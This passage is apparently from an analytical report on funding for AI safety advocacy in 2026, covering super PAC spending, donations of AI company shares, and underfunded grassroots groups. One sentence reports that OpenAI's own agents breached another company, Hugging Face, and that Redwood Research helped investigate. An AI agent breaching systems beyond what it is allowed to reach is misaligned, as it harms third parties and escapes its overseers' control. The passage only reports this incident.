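More money followed in the autumn, much of it through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the committee Guardrails Alliance had disclosed $1.65 million in new donations and that another, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws who was running for Congress.

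The main opposing committee, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, though it and its affiliates still had more than $20 million. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

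Hashim and Irwin attribute some of the pro-safety committees' money to employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't say how much. The employees' objections to Brockman's gift may have mattered more, since the $25 million he withdrew was several times larger than any of the new pro-safety sums.

These sums cannot be added up, because they include donations, planned spending and a transfer between groups. They also came just before the November elections, when political giving is at its highest, so they are a poor guide to giving in 2027. Little of this money would otherwise have gone to MIRI, because MIRI cannot spend on elections and donors who want Congress to regulate AI companies may not want governments to halt those companies' work.

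The election spending also revived the fear that advocacy would turn AI safety into a partisan issue. In late November, garrison (2026) told funders in the forum post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* not to hold back for this reason. The post argued that partisan criticism works when the public already agrees with it, citing President Trump's retreat on tariffs. On this view, donors should fund groups on the left and the right that already have large audiences. The examples show that a politician can give way under partisan attack, but they don't address Moskovitz's older worry that political opponents would punish a donor by attacking everything else the donor funded.

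### Paying for a halt with AI shares

An Anthropic employee who gives shares to MIRI is funding a campaign to halt advanced AI development, which would destroy much of the value of the employee's remaining shares if it succeeded. Some may give anyway, because they think the danger is real or in case they are wrong about their employer. But people who believed this development should stop would probably not have stayed at the company, so its staff as a group are unlikely to fund a halt. They are more likely to fund safety research or advocacy for regulation that Anthropic could accept, as the company's own political giving also suggests.

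Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has funded its opponents. But he and Tuna had already moved their stake to a nonprofit, so a fall in its value would not make them poorer. An employee who still owns shares would find it harder to make such a gift.

Accepting such money could also damage an advocacy group's credibility. Gamboa reported that critics told the Associated Press that AI companies make charitable pledges to win goodwill from a worried public. If a group took money from Anthropic's founders, people would ask whether it had gone easy on Anthropic. MIRI hasn't said who gave it $2.9 million or how that donor became rich, so outsiders can't tell whether it already has donors of this kind.

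The pledged money could also lose much of its value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on a draft reported that Claude's estimate was 10 percent and said their own guess would have been higher. Such a fall would cut the founders' $112 billion pledge to about $22 billion. Chen suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depended heavily on AI. If so, both men could have much less to give at the same time, and advocacy groups that relied on them would have few other donors to approach.

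Another comment on Chen's draft was that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be much less useful if the industry collapsed. That is true if the industry collapses because AI has stopped improving, but not if a government shuts down Anthropic in favor of a rival's system, a case Chen mentioned. The donors' shares would then be worth little, but the danger would remain.

A campaign that relied on gifts of AI company shares could also lose its income just when it won a ban on superintelligence. The companies' remaining owners would then have strong reason to try to overturn the ban, and Miotti has written that keeping it in force would need constant vigilance. The best protection is to raise money before a ban and keep it in something other than AI shares.

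### Who was still short of money

Large gifts to a few organizations did little for groups that try to organize ordinary citizens. Gates (2026) surveyed these groups in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* and wrote that both the charities and the 501(c)(4)s were very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates thought that groups used to having little money become too cautious to act on their ambitions, and that the groups needed money within weeks rather than months because the chance to slow AI development might be brief.

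Gates had a personal interest in the subject because Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, in January 2026 and led it until August. The group invited readers to donate in a post on the EA Forum. Most groups in Gates's survey had also written their own descriptions, which nobody had checked. The complaint is still plausible, because it matches where the known money went. Moskovitz's $10 million went to an organization with a 25-year history, and Anthropic's $20 million went to one tied to election spending. The largest known grants to a grassroots group in 2026 were the roughly $1.5 million that SFF recommended for PauseAI Global. Grassroots groups also lack some of what helped MIRI with rich donors, such as a bestselling book and staff those donors had known for years.

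Coefficient Giving was preparing to grow, but its known 2026 commitments don't suggest a new policy on advocacy. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health work, to $1 billion. In AI, it was supporting Redwood Research, a technical safety group, with a $36 million grant, more than three times what Moskovitz gave MIRI. OpenAI had brought in Redwood to help investigate a breach of another company, Hugging Face, by OpenAI's own agents. The work served the public interest and involved confronting a leading AI company, but it was an expert investigation, not a campaign. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might expand greatly and that there was plenty of room for funders with other approaches.

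Other institutions were also putting new money into policy, though not necessarily into campaigns. In the autumn of 2026, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, which had earlier turned down the Center for AI Policy, offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. They invited researchers, writers, builders and meeting organizers to apply, and promised decisions within eight weeks. A grassroots group working on this subject could have had an answer almost as fast as Gates wanted, but the call was mainly for people with policy ideas.

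New donors from the AI companies will need advice on where to give, and their choice of adviser may decide how much advocacy receives. One possible source of advice is Lightcone Commons, a platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, whose head had criticized Open Philanthropy's caution. Donors on the platform can rely on shared evaluators and split the cost of a grant with others who like the same project. Lightcone drew on its experience with SFF's method, under which a few enthusiastic evaluators had secured MIRI's 2025 award. Donors make no advance commitment and can leave at any time, which should make it easier for newly rich engineers to try funding advocacy but harder for advocacy groups to count on their support the following year.
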